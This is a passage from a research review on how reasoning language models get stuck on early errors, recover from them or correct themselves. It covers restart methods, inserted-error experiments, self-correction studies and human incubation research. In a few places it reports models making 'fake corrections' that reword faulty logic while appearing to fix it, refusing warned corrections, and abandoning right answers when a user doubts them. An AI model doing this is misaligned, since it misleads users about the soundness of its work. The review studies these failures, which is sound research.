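With the 20B model, removing the trap rescued about 11 more chains per 100 than restarting from an attempted repair. This is evidence that some early errors cause failures, and that a model may be unable to fix a mistake even when restarted from a point where the chain already contained doubts about it.

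But more than 80% of the restarts still failed after the cut meant to remove the trap. Many of these problems may have been too hard for the models. Other restarts may have failed because the cut was in the wrong place, since a cut that comes too late leaves the trap in. In a separate test, the predictor found the exact segment for only 29% of the traps it detected and came within three segments for 55%, in chains that averaged 56 segments. More accurate cuts might therefore rescue more chains. The comparison doesn't include full restarts on the same problems, which would help show how many of them the models could solve at all.

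The comparison also favours early cuts. As in ParaThinker's prefix test, keeping more of a failed chain lowers any solver's success rate. Cutting before the trap always keeps less of the chain than cutting at a later repair, and 44% of the traps came in the first fifth of the chain, whereas a random cut falls halfway through on average. Later cuts may also have left the model less room to recover, because the prefix and continuation together had to fit within 32,000 tokens when the team estimated escape probabilities. A cut at 24,000 tokens left only 8,000 for the continuation.

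Models escaped 16% to 20% of traps in the first fifth of a chain, but 10% to 11% of those in the last fifth. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because an early mistake leaves more of the chain in which to correct it. The result counts against the idea that the earliest mistakes are always the hardest to undo. It doesn't refute entrenchment, because the team measured how early the trap came, not how much elaboration followed it.

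### Restarting only when it seems necessary

Chen and colleagues turned the predictor into a restart method, TAAR, which also estimates a chain's chance of recovering by itself. If that chance is at least 60%, the software leaves the chain alone. If it is between 10% and 60%, the software cuts the chain before the predicted trap and samples again from there. At 10% or below, it also raises the temperature or adds a sentence telling the model to rethink the problem from scratch.

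Average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 64.5% to 69.1% for the 8B model. The 4B and 20B models gained less than two points, and the 120B model fell from 80.6% to 79.2%. By the paper's own count, the method used 20% to 39% more tokens than ordinary sampling, depending on the model, although the paper describes the comparison as one with a fixed budget.

A simpler version of the method restarted at every detected trap, whatever the estimated chance of recovery. With this version, the 20B model scored 69.1% on four of the benchmarks, compared with 71.5% for its ordinary chains and 73.9% with the full method. If nearly every trap led to failure, restarting at all of them should have raised the score. The drop suggests that many of the detected traps were false alarms or mistakes that the model would have corrected anyway.

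Finding the trap also raised scores only slightly compared with always cutting at a fixed early point. When the team always cut at the 25% point, the 4B model scored 54.1% and the 20B model 72.6%, which is 2.3 and 1.3 points below the full method.

### Adding an error to the chain

Researchers can also insert an error into a chain and see whether the model recovers. Because they choose which chains receive the error, they don't have to start from chains that failed.

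Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, placed text at the start of a model's reasoning chain and let the model continue. Some of the texts were rambling with no content, and some were solutions to a completely different question. Others were solutions to a slightly altered version of the question, such as (2 + 3i)6 − 3i instead of (1 + 2i)6 − 3i, or attempts at the right question that reached a wrong answer.

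Accuracy fell for all four kinds of text, by up to 92% of its original value. When asked, the larger models could nearly always identify an irrelevant text, but they often followed it when it appeared in their own chain. With short irrelevant texts, the smallest DeepSeek distilled model tested scored 1.3 times as high as the largest.

Yang and colleagues read 30 of the largest model's failures after short irrelevant texts. In 29 of them, the model rechecked its work at least once, but it checked only details within the irrelevant problem and never detected that it was solving the wrong one. This looks much like the chess masters' search for a shorter mate. But the masters had found their idea themselves, whereas the model was given the irrelevant text and would be unlikely to produce it unprompted, for example by writing about photosynthesis when asked about a polynomial.

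Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Process or Result?*, made a much smaller change. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied two large numbers to get 159,973,388,714,262. The team changed one digit, making it 159,973,389,714,262, and put the altered number in a new prompt under the words "Below is your previous thought". R1 worked through the multiplication again and gave the altered number, even though its steps didn't lead to it.

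This is a poor test of lock-in because the false result was in the user's message, labeled as the model's own. A model may defer to it for the same reason it follows other things users tell it. The team's test on word problems also had only six questions, on which R1 always adopted the altered digit and OpenAI's o3-mini never did.

*Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), reports nearly the opposite result. The researchers took chains in which a model had reached the right answer, cut them at five points between 10% and 90% of their length, and changed the last step. One change added a faulty step, and another inserted a false mathematical fact. They then sampled eight continuations from each altered chain and counted the model as recovered if at least five were right.

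Most of their nine models recovered nearly every time. For example, after a false claim about multiplying by 9, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the question. On problems from other fields, the two strongest models had a chance to reason after each faulty step and stayed above 99% accuracy even after five. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often.

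This study's results probably differ from Yang's because the designs differ. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, and they inserted each altered step after correct work by the same model. Yang's team put the foreign text first, and their wrong solutions continued to a final answer. Von Recum's design makes it easy to attribute failures to the inserted error, but it leaves out the hard problems, where lock-in would matter most.

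Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered one step in chains that had led to a right answer and made the model continue from there. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model that isn't trained to reason at length, numerical errors led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school-level word problems and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. Difficulty makes errors and failures occur together, but it also seems to make an error more harmful. An average over easy and hard problems can therefore hide a large effect on the hard ones.

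Some of those wrong answers might have occurred anyway, since a model that solved a hard problem once may fail when it tries again. Human annotators reviewed a sample of wrong answers on the hardest benchmark and judged that 40% of the continuations had ignored the inserted error. The small reasoning model in the study also passed on fewer errors than the two ordinary models.

### Is somebody else's text a fair test?

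A model processes the tokens in its prefix the same way whether it generated them or a researcher inserted them, so authorship alone can't affect its output. The effect of inserted text depends on whether it resembles what the model would have written.

Von Recum and colleagues tested this by having one model continue another's chain after an alteration. QwQ-32B recovered on 97.1% of problems when a 1.5B model had written the chain, and on 99.3% when it had written the chain itself. The 1.5B model recovered on 67.1% with QwQ's chain and 65.3% with its own. Recovery depended far more on the ability of the model continuing the chain than on which model had written it. But all the chains came from successful attempts by reasoning models, so the result may not hold for failed attempts or other kinds of text.

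Having an ordinary language model paraphrase the chain so far, without changing its meaning, lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, including the false facts. The paraphrase removed most of the expressions of doubt. When the reasoning models continued from it, 8% of their sentences expressed doubt, compared with about 15% in untouched chains. Part of the harm from inserted text may therefore come from its confident tone rather than its errors.

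The bias could also go the other way. A model's own mistakes are plausible to it, which may make them harder to detect than an unrelated paragraph about the American Civil War. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the errors they test don't occur naturally, but argue that natural ones are hard to locate or even define.

Inserting text the model didn't write is a fair way to test what happens when a web page or another program puts misleading material into a chain. A test for lock-in should insert an error the model made itself. The LaBoR benchmark is a reasonable compromise, because a reasoning model wrote the benchmark's flawed first steps.

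### A wrong start in a grid puzzle

In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) counted premature commitments and tested their effect. In one of their puzzles, Bridges, the solver must connect all the numbered islands, giving each island as many bridges as its number. A language model checked DeepSeek V3.2's reasoning chains for several kinds of error. It labelled a chain as prematurely committed if DeepSeek adopted a provably wrong arrangement and kept to it for at least three steps. It gave this label to 32% of 455 failed chains across five kinds of puzzle.

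The team then gave DeepSeek V3.2 partly solved puzzles to continue. In the baseline, about 15% of the correct solution was already in place. To simulate premature commitment, the team replaced these moves with a sequence that went wrong at the first move but didn't yet break any rule.

| DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on Bridges | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct start | 91.7% | 82.0% | 32.0% | 66.2% |
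| Wrong start | 93.9% | 43.0% | 8.0% | 45.4% |

Accuracy was 20.8 points lower overall after a wrong start than after a correct one, and 11.3 points lower on Undead, a puzzle about placing monsters among mirrors. Difficulty can't explain these drops, since both starts were compared at the same difficulty level. The correct start also doesn't seem to have given the baseline an unfair advantage. On similar puzzles with no moves in place, the model scored 74.0% on Bridges and 44.0% on Undead, compared with 66.2% and 44.7% in the baseline.

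This is the best evidence here that a wrong start can cause failure in a capable reasoning model. The effect again depends on difficulty, because the model recovered completely on easy Bridges puzzles. One weakness is that a solver program made the wrong moves, and the model's task was to continue from them. On harder puzzles the model may have treated those moves as fixed, although it must have undone them on the easy ones.

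The experiment also shows that we can't judge an error's effect by how often it appears in failed chains. Needless repetition appeared in 33% of them, about as often as premature commitment, but adding it to the starting moves had no statistically significant effect. Violations of the puzzle's rules appeared in only 4%, yet adding one lowered accuracy by about 11 points on both puzzles. The 89% in *Thinking Traps* is the same sort of count, so we can't tell from it alone how many failures the traps caused.

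### Does more elaboration make an error harder to leave?

All of these experiments bear on lock-in. The evidence on entrenchment is much weaker.

The most relevant result comes from Feng and colleagues, who edited failed chains from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. They identified a branch that the model had tried and abandoned, then had the model continue with the branch left in, replaced by a short summary, or removed. They didn't limit the length of the continuation, so a lack of room can't explain the differences between the three conditions.

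| Share of continuations reaching the right answer | Branch left in | Branch summarised | Branch removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned branch | 20.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned branch | 9.7% | 22.6% | 23.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, first abandoned branch | 28.1% | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, last abandoned branch | 16.5% | 25.2% | 27.3% |

Any solver does better with less of a failed chain in front of it, so the gains from removing the branch don't by themselves show entrenchment. The summaries are more informative because they keep the failed idea but drop most of the text about it. In three of the four rows, a summary helped almost as much as removing the branch. This suggests that the detailed working caused most of the harm, as we would expect from entrenchment. But a summary may also leave out specific wrong results and make it clearer that the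 attempt failed. The model had also already abandoned these branches, whereas entrenchment concerns whether it abandons them at all.

Yang and colleagues varied length more directly by cutting their irrelevant texts to 10%, 33% or 66% of their full length. The smaller models recovered better from the shorter versions. Slightly altered questions also did more damage when the whole solution was present. However, cutting the texts changed their content as well as their length. The 10% versions often only restated the question and outlined a plan, while the full versions contained a finished answer that the model could copy.

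TopoBench included controls for length. Repeating correct moves to lengthen the prefix barely changed accuracy on either puzzle. A second control, which the paper calls random, made no difference on Bridges but lowered accuracy by 9 points on Undead. So extra text can lower accuracy even when it doesn't elaborate on a wrong start.

To isolate entrenchment, researchers could take a wrong step that a model wrote itself and add 0, 500, 2,000 or 8,000 tokens that develop its consequences. They would need to assign these lengths in advance, because chains that keep to a mistake for 8,000 tokens without intervention may have been unusually unlikely to correct it from the start. The added text should introduce no new mistakes and stop before a final answer. The model could then write up to the same number of further tokens after each version, say 16,000, so that the longer versions don't leave it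 less room.

A second set of chains would receive equally long text that doesn't depend on the mistake, such as correct facts about the problem written in the same style. The researchers would record how often the model abandons the wrong step in its next 1,000 tokens and how often it reaches the right answer. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in abandonment from 20% to 15%, they would need about 900 independent continuations at each length, which is feasible with an open model.

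If the model abandoned the early error less often after added elaboration than after the neutral text, that would be evidence of entrenchment. If both kinds of text reduced the abandonment rate equally, the problem would be long prefixes in general, and the model would probably also have trouble using correct steps from far back in its chain.

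## Whether reconsidering corrects wrong answers

An early mistake matters less if the model catches it when it reviews its answer. By 2023, several research teams had reported that language models could do this. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that some of these results depended on the teams using the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model kept revising only while its answer was wrong.

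Huang and colleagues removed this help. They asked each model to answer, review its answer for problems, and then answer again based on its review.

| Accuracy | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
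| GPT-4, commonsense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, commonsense questions | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Reviewing lowered accuracy in every row, though some of the drops are small. GPT-4's four-point drop in mathematics, for example, is only eight of 200 questions.

Two rates determine such results. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $c$ the correction rate (the share of wrong answers that reconsideration turns into right ones) and $s$ the spoiling rate (the share of right answers that it turns into wrong ones). The final accuracy is then

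$$a' = a(1 - s) + (1 - a)c.$$

Reconsidering raises accuracy only if $c/s$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's initial accuracy, $c$ is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, and $s$ is the share of its right answers that it spoils. A model that is right half the time only needs to correct at a higher rate than it spoils. GPT-4, which started at 95.5%, would have needed a correction rate more than 21 times its spoiling rate.

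Stopping the model as soon as its answer is right makes $s$ zero, so accuracy can't fall. When GPT-3.5 was stopped this way, its score in mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, which means it corrected about 35% of its wrong answers. It could often reach the right answer on another try, but on its own it couldn't tell which answers to change, as Huang and colleagues also conclude.

### Errors in the model's own reply

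Training has since improved models' ability to correct themselves. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, concluded that large-scale fine-tuning (further training on examples) makes self-correction possible. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) helps explain why.

Tsui took a wrong statement, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, and put it either in the user's message or at the beginning of the model's own reply. Everything else stayed the same. Tsui then measured how often the model still reached the right answer and defined the "blind spot" as

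$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}.$$

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. At that average, a model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message would recover from only 28% of the same errors in its own reply. Lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the errors are the same in both cases.

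Part of the explanation may be that the models stop too soon. In the 1 + 1 example, the model ends its reply right after the wrong answer. When Tsui added "Wait" after the error, so that the model had to continue, the blind spot shrank by 89% on average without any training. The problem may therefore have been a failure to start checking, more than fixation on the error.

Reasoning models usually start reconsidering without prompting, and their blind spot was small or negative. The ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 recovered from 56.7% of the errors, compared with 90.8% for its reasoning counterpart, R1. Adding "Wait" to V3's replies raised its recovery rate to 90.2%.

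Tsui traces the difference to training examples. In most of the ordinary datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large collections of reasoning chains, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning examples, its blind spot on arithmetic and mathematics shrank by 76%. Nearly all of the examples were non-mathematical, so they probably taught the model a general habit of checking rather than mathematics.

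These results concern inserted errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them back to the models in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, and may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest. This test also doesn't measure how selective the models are, because every statement they saw was wrong, so a model that contradicts users too readily would do well on it.

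### What happens after the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what reasoning models do after reaching an answer on their own. They collected 3,427 reasoning chains from each of eight models (7 to 685 billion parameters) on five sets of mathematics problems. Another language model marked each line that gave a possible answer, and a program checked whether each answer was right. The researchers counted everything after the first answer as reflection.

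Kang and colleagues conclude that reflection mostly confirms the answer the model already has. More than 90% of the reflections they studied either confirmed a right answer or repeated the same wrong one. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

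The 90% figure includes right answers that the model was right to keep, so it is easy to misread. Suppose a model writes 100 chains, and 80 have a right first answer that it rechecks five times. The other 20 have a wrong first answer that it rechecks three times, and it corrects five of these. Only five of the 460 reflections, or about 1%, correct anything, but the model has corrected a quarter of its wrong answers. The share of reflections that correct something depends heavily on how often the model is right at first and how many times it rechecks right answers. On the easiest of the five sets, one model gave an average of more than nine answers per chain.

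### How many wrong answers the models correct

Kang and colleagues don't report correction rates, but their accuracy figures give a minimum. Solving the earlier equation for $c$ gives

$$c = \frac{a' - a + as}{1 - a} \geq \frac{a' - a}{1 - a}.$$

For example, if a model is right 75% of the time at first and 78% at the end, it must have corrected at least 12% of its wrong answers (3 of every 25). If it also changed 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, it must have corrected 18% of its wrong answers to reach 78%.

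| | First answer right | Final answer right | Minimum correction rate, all five sets | Minimum on MATH500 (easiest) | Minimum on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% | 45% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% | 38% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% | 29% | 2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 67% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% | 34% | 8% |
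| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% | 33% | 10% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% | 50% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% | 67% | 3% |

These models corrected at least 7% to 19% of their wrong answers overall. On the easiest set, two of them corrected about two-thirds. On hard contest problems, the minimum correction rate is 10% or less for every model, although the true rates could be higher.

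The MATH500 rates are less certain than they look. Qwen3-8B's first answer was wrong on about 39 of the 500 problems, and by the end it had a net gain of 26 correct answers. But when people checked a sample of the extracted answers, they rejected about 6% of them. Some of those 39 answers may therefore have been fragments or badly formatted versions of a right answer, in which case the model "corrected" them just by writing them out properly.

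Even small gains in accuracy show that the models correct wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoil right ones. Before reconsidering, Qwen3-8B had more than four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so equal rates would have lowered its accuracy, but it rose by 3.5 points. GPT-3.5 in 2023 did not show this selectivity.

A second experiment confirms that the gain comes from the reflection itself. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect Qwen3-8B's first answer and stopped the reasoning there. This cut token use by 30% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that reflection had seemed to add.

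Training improved first answers much more than corrections. In two models that Kang's team compared before and after reinforcement learning, first answers improved by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. The team also trained two ordinary models on example chains and varied the share that contained a successful correction from none to all, but the share made no difference to how well the models corrected themselves. After a wrong answer, the next answer was right only 4% to 6% of the time. Still, five independent tries at 5% each would produce at least one right answer about 23% of the time.

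This does not necessarily conflict with Tsui's finding that training on reasoning chains teaches models to correct errors, because the two studies measure different stages. The low rates apply only to answers the model has already reached, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 wrote an average of 11,823 tokens on AIME 2025 problems before its first answer. If it made a mistake at token 2,000 and fixed it at token 3,000, Kang's method would count the fix as part of reaching the first answer, not as reflection. Better first answers may therefore come partly from better self-correction along the way.

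### Later solutions and fake corrections

In *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reach the harsher conclusion that a model's first solution is usually its best and later ones tend to do harm. They compared the first solution in each chain with the later ones, using five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

When the first solution was wrong, the later ones were right 5% to 8% of the time on AIME and 1% to 4% on GPQA-Diamond, by our calculation from the paper's table. The paper reports that 75% to 83% of later solutions were wrong after a wrong first one, which suggests more correction than occurred. Those percentages are shares of all cases except the ones in which both solutions were right, so the total includes cases in which a right solution led to a wrong one. We can't calculate how often right solutions led to wrong ones, because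 the table omits the cases in which both were right.

In the table, Qwen3-8B followed a right solution with a wrong one in 15.5% of cases on AIME 2025, and did the reverse in only 5.4%. If the final answer always matched the later solution, reconsidering would lower accuracy. But in Kang's data, the same model gained 2.9 points on the same problems. The results probably differ because Jiang's team judged the later solutions, while Kang's team judged the final answer. A model can waste tokens on a second method that gives a wrong result and still submit its first answer.

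Jiang and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-8B corrects a mistake when warned that it has made one. They took errors from the first fifth of a chain and inserted the warning at different later points. When the warning came during the model's first solution, the model properly corrected 67.1% of the errors. In 32.4% of cases it made what they call a fake correction, changing the wording but keeping the same faulty logic. When the warning came during later solutions, the model made fake corrections 64.2% of the time and refused to correct the error 31.1% of the time, which leaves about 5% for real corrections.

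This result is some evidence of entrenchment, because the errors were all early and the researchers chose when to insert the warning. However, the model may have already fixed the easy errors before the later warnings. The chain also contains a complete answer by then, so its length isn't the only difference.

### Asking for a better kind of reflection

The usual recheck may fail because it repeats the same steps. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, labelled each step in a large set of reasoning chains, mostly from DeepSeek-R1. The chains often included checks of whether a result looked right, but rarely an analysis of why an attempt had failed or a resulting change of strategy. R1 corrected a wrong answer in only five cases, each time by changing its format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

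The team then took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct a wrong answer and cut the chain right after that answer. They prompted the model to look for the cause of the error, consider what would have happened if it had done something else, and adjust its strategy. The model then reached the right answer in 43 of the 62 cases (69%).

The prompt may have produced this large effect by improving the reflection, or the model may have succeeded because it got another try. The team doesn't report how often the model succeeds if they cut the chain in the same place and just tell it to try again. Asking the model for the cause of an error also suggests that it made an error, much as using the correct answers did in the experiments that Huang and colleagues criticised.

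The experiment also included no right answers, so it didn't measure how often the prompt would lead R1 to change a right answer to a wrong one. In the team's AIME data, R1 was right on 87% of the problems. If the prompt corrected 69% of the wrong answers there, accuracy would rise by 9 points. But if it also led R1 to abandon just over 10% of its right answers, the gain would disappear.

Newer models may need less prompting. The team repeated the analysis with MiniMax-M2, a later reasoning model, and found that its self-checks were more effective.

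### When the second attempt has the same fault

Mathematics problems have one right answer, and a contradiction can reveal a mistake, but open-ended work often gives no such signal. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In one well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people want to say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

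The models had to write questions that each had a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, without copying existing puzzles. Of the first 256 questions, 59 passed. The researchers then told each model which of its questions had failed, had it explain why and write advice for itself, and let it try again. The average pass rate rose from 23% to 44%, though it couldn't have fallen, because each model kept the questions that had already passed.

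Among 567 failed second attempts, 85% had the same kind of fault as the first. For example, a model accused of copying would copy again. Many of these repeats would have happened by chance, because a few kinds of fault were very common. When the researchers shuffled the faults at random, 75% still matched. The models repeated a fault about 11 percentage points more often than chance would predict. That difference is statistically clear, but it is much weaker evidence of fixation than the 85% suggests.

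Reasoning models gained no more from reflection than other models did. The paper's main comparison shows them gaining less, but its figures for individual models give an average gain of about 22 points for both groups. A plain instruction to replace the failed questions worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, so much of the improvement probably came from trying again.

The study is small, with eight sessions per model, and its results depend heavily on the judges' scores. Three language models scored every question, and a question failed if any one of them marked it as faulty. All three were also among the models being tested. Their scores agreed only moderately with human graders' scores (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Some of the repeated faults may therefore be repeated mistakes by the judges.

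### Writing "let me check the image again"

A check can fail because the model repeats its reasoning instead of going back to the evidence. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They gave models a picture and a question and let them reason to an answer. They then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's own text and replaced the picture with a similar one that had a different answer, for instance because a number in a diagram had changed. A model that looked at the new picture should have given the new answer.

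The team tested 15 open models on 800 pairs of images. In a second test, they kept the same reasoning but replaced the model's own sentence with a user message asking it to check the image again.

| Accuracy on the new picture | With no earlier reasoning | After the model's own "let me check" | After the user's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary version | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning version | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
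| Qwen3-VL-235B, ordinary version | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, reasoning version | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

The larger reasoning model lost 55 points after the sentence added to its own reasoning, but recovered nearly all of them after the user's request. It could therefore read the new picture even with the old reasoning in its context. Larger models did no better, and the reasoning versions lost more than the ordinary ones. The added sentence doesn't explain the failure, because accuracy was about the same or lower when the researchers instead swapped the picture where the models wrote "wait" on their own.

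The researchers also measured how much weight the network gave to the picture before and after each kind of prompt. The user's request raised it about twice as much as the model's own sentence did. When they artificially doubled the weight on the picture, the smaller reasoning model's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%. This is good evidence that too little weight on the picture causes part of the failure, though accuracy was still well below the 76% the model reached with no earlier reasoning.

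The models described a search that they hardly made, as did the chess players whose eyes kept returning to the familiar mate. But the picture changed partway through, so the models' text no longer matched it, whereas the players' board stayed the same and had a good solution on it. A person who had taken careful notes on a diagram might also trust the notes, because diagrams don't normally change halfway through a question. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of how often a model would fix its own misreading of a picture that stays the same.

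Accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers kept more of the earlier reasoning, from none of it to all of it. They attribute this to longer reasoning making the model rely less on the picture. But a longer excerpt also contains more of the old answer, so it isn't clear that length is the cause. Length alone can't cause the failure, since the user's request worked with all of the old reasoning in place.

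### Stubborn and pliable at once

Besides keeping wrong answers, models can give up right ones when somebody questions them. If accuracy falls from $a$ to $a'$, the model must have changed at least $(a - a')/a$ of its right answers to wrong ones. In Huang's results, GPT-3.5 abandoned at least half of its right answers to the commonsense questions after a single review. Llama-2 abandoned at least 41% of its right answers to those questions and at least 30% in mathematics. For GPT-4 in mathematics, the minimum was only 4%.

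Llama-2 did this after a fairly neutral request to assume that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect". Huang and colleagues suggest that the request itself pushed the models towards a different option, especially when several options looked plausible. A user who insists that a right answer is wrong would presumably push harder, so these figures may understate how readily the same models would give in to such a user.

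Some models change their answers less readily. Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, had GPT-4o review its answers to medical questions up to ten times, stopping when it accepted an answer. It accepted its first answer more than 85% of the time. Its accuracy rose by 1 point on one set of questions and fell by 0.8 and 1.8 points on the other two. These losses are much smaller than those of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, but the gain is also very small.

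The same model can stick to an answer in its own chain but change it readily in a conversation, because different text prompts it to reconsider. In training text, a sentence such as "let me check" after a finished answer is often followed by a confirmation, so the model will tend to write one. A user's request for a second look suggests that something may be wrong. Shi and Tsui both found that models responded much better when the same content appeared on the user's side of the conversation.

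A model can look stubborn when it checks its own answers and pliable when a user doubts them, even if neither tendency depends on whether the answers are right. Suppose it has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. If its own checks change 5% of each group, it changes four right answers and only one wrong one. If a user's doubt makes it change 40% of each group, it changes 32 right answers and eight wrong ones. The user's doubt makes the model change more answers without making it any better at picking out the wrong ones.

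Kang's results show that today's reasoning models do better than this when they check their own work, since they correct wrong answers at a much higher rate than they spoil right ones. We know less about how selective they are when a user asks them to reconsider. The old answer was always wrong in Shi's experiment, and the statement in the user's message was always wrong in Tsui's, so a model could do well in either by being willing to change. The obvious control for Shi's test is to leave the picture unchanged, ask the model to look again, and count how many right answers it gives up.

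## Whether what frees people from mental set also frees models

Psychologists have tried many ways to free people from mental set, including breaks, warnings, hints and second opinions. If a stuck model resembles a stuck person, the same interventions should help it, and for the same reasons. The reasons matter because some interventions also help a solver that isn't stuck. For example, asking five people instead of one usually gives a better answer even if none of them is fixated.

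### Taking a break

Incubation, or setting a problem aside for a while, is the best-studied remedy. Sio and Ormerod (2009), in *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, combined earlier experiments and found that it helps. Gilhooly (2016), in *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, reports that their average effect was 0.29 standard deviations across 117 studies, which means the average person who takes a break does better than about 61% of people who work straight through. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, found a somewhat larger average of 0.39 across 52 studies (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.53).

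In Sio and Ormerod's analysis, breaks helped more on open-ended tasks, such as listing unusual uses for a brick, than on puzzles with a single answer. They also helped more after a longer period of initial work, and less when people spent the break on something demanding. On verbal puzzles, an easy task during the break worked better than rest. But Liu and colleagues found that the difficulty of the task during the break made no difference, so its effect is uncertain.

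One explanation is that people forget whatever was misleading them. Gilhooly describes the experiment behind this explanation, in which Smith and Blankenship (1991) gave people word problems with misleading cues, let those who failed take breaks of different lengths, and then tested their memory of the cues and their ability to solve the problems. People forgot more after longer breaks, and those who had forgotten a misleading cue were more likely to find the answer. Later online tests with anagrams and word-association puzzles fit this explanation, because breaks helped only when people had received misleading cues. Liu and colleagues also found that the type of cue matters, but in their summary they describe the effect with misleading cues as both stronger and "more negative", so its direction is unclear.

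In *Old Problems in New Contexts*, Smith and Beda (2019) tested whether fixation can depend on a person's surroundings. They used puzzles in which the solver must find one word that goes with three others, such as *luck*, *belly* and *pie* (the answer is *pot*). Students first memorised misleading partners for the three words (*fortune*, *fat* and *chart*), shown over a photo of a place. They then had five seconds to solve the puzzle, shown over the same photo. They got a second try either almost immediately or two to three minutes later, with the old photo or a new one.

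In two experiments by Smith and Beda, 266 students solved more of the puzzles they had missed when they tried again after a delay. A new photo helped further, but only after the delay. The photo's benefit was small (about 0.2 standard deviations), and the difference between the immediate and delayed tests was significant only when Smith and Beda combined both experiments. They suggest that a few seconds after failing, a person is still in much the same mental context, whatever the photo shows.

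Forgetting can't explain every benefit of a break. Gilhooly describes an experiment in which people who had reached an impasse on a geometry puzzle did as well after 4 minutes away from it as after 12. Turning their attention elsewhere may have been enough. In other experiments, a break helped even when people took it right after reading the instructions, before they could have become fixated on anything. Gilhooly sees this as evidence that people work on problems unconsciously.

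None of this can happen to a paused language model, which computes nothing during the pause and keeps the same prefix. The nearest counterpart to a break is a restart. According to the forgetting account, a break helps because people gradually forget some of their wrong approach, and a restart removes all of it at once. But a restart also deletes everything useful in the chain. A person who comes back from a break usually remembers some partial results and which approach failed, while a fresh chain has no record of the failure and may begin the same way again.

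This difference also affects how to interpret Sio and Ormerod's finding that breaks help more after longer initial work. That could be because longer work creates a stronger fixation for the break to undo, which would be human evidence for entrenchment, or because it gives people more knowledge to use when they return. A full restart keeps nothing, so a model's chance of success is the same whether the discarded chain had 1,000 tokens or 20,000. If restarting became more valuable as chains got longer, it would be because continuing them had become less likely to succeed.

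### Asking the same person twice

In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people for their best guesses on eight general-knowledge questions, then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess on each. The average of a person's two guesses was generally more accurate than a single guess. Some people gave their second guess three weeks later, and averaging helped them more. A 2014 replication by Steegen and colleagues also found that the average was more accurate than either guess, according to a statistics exercise, McGraw Hill's *Vanpaemel Crowd Within Effects Activities*.

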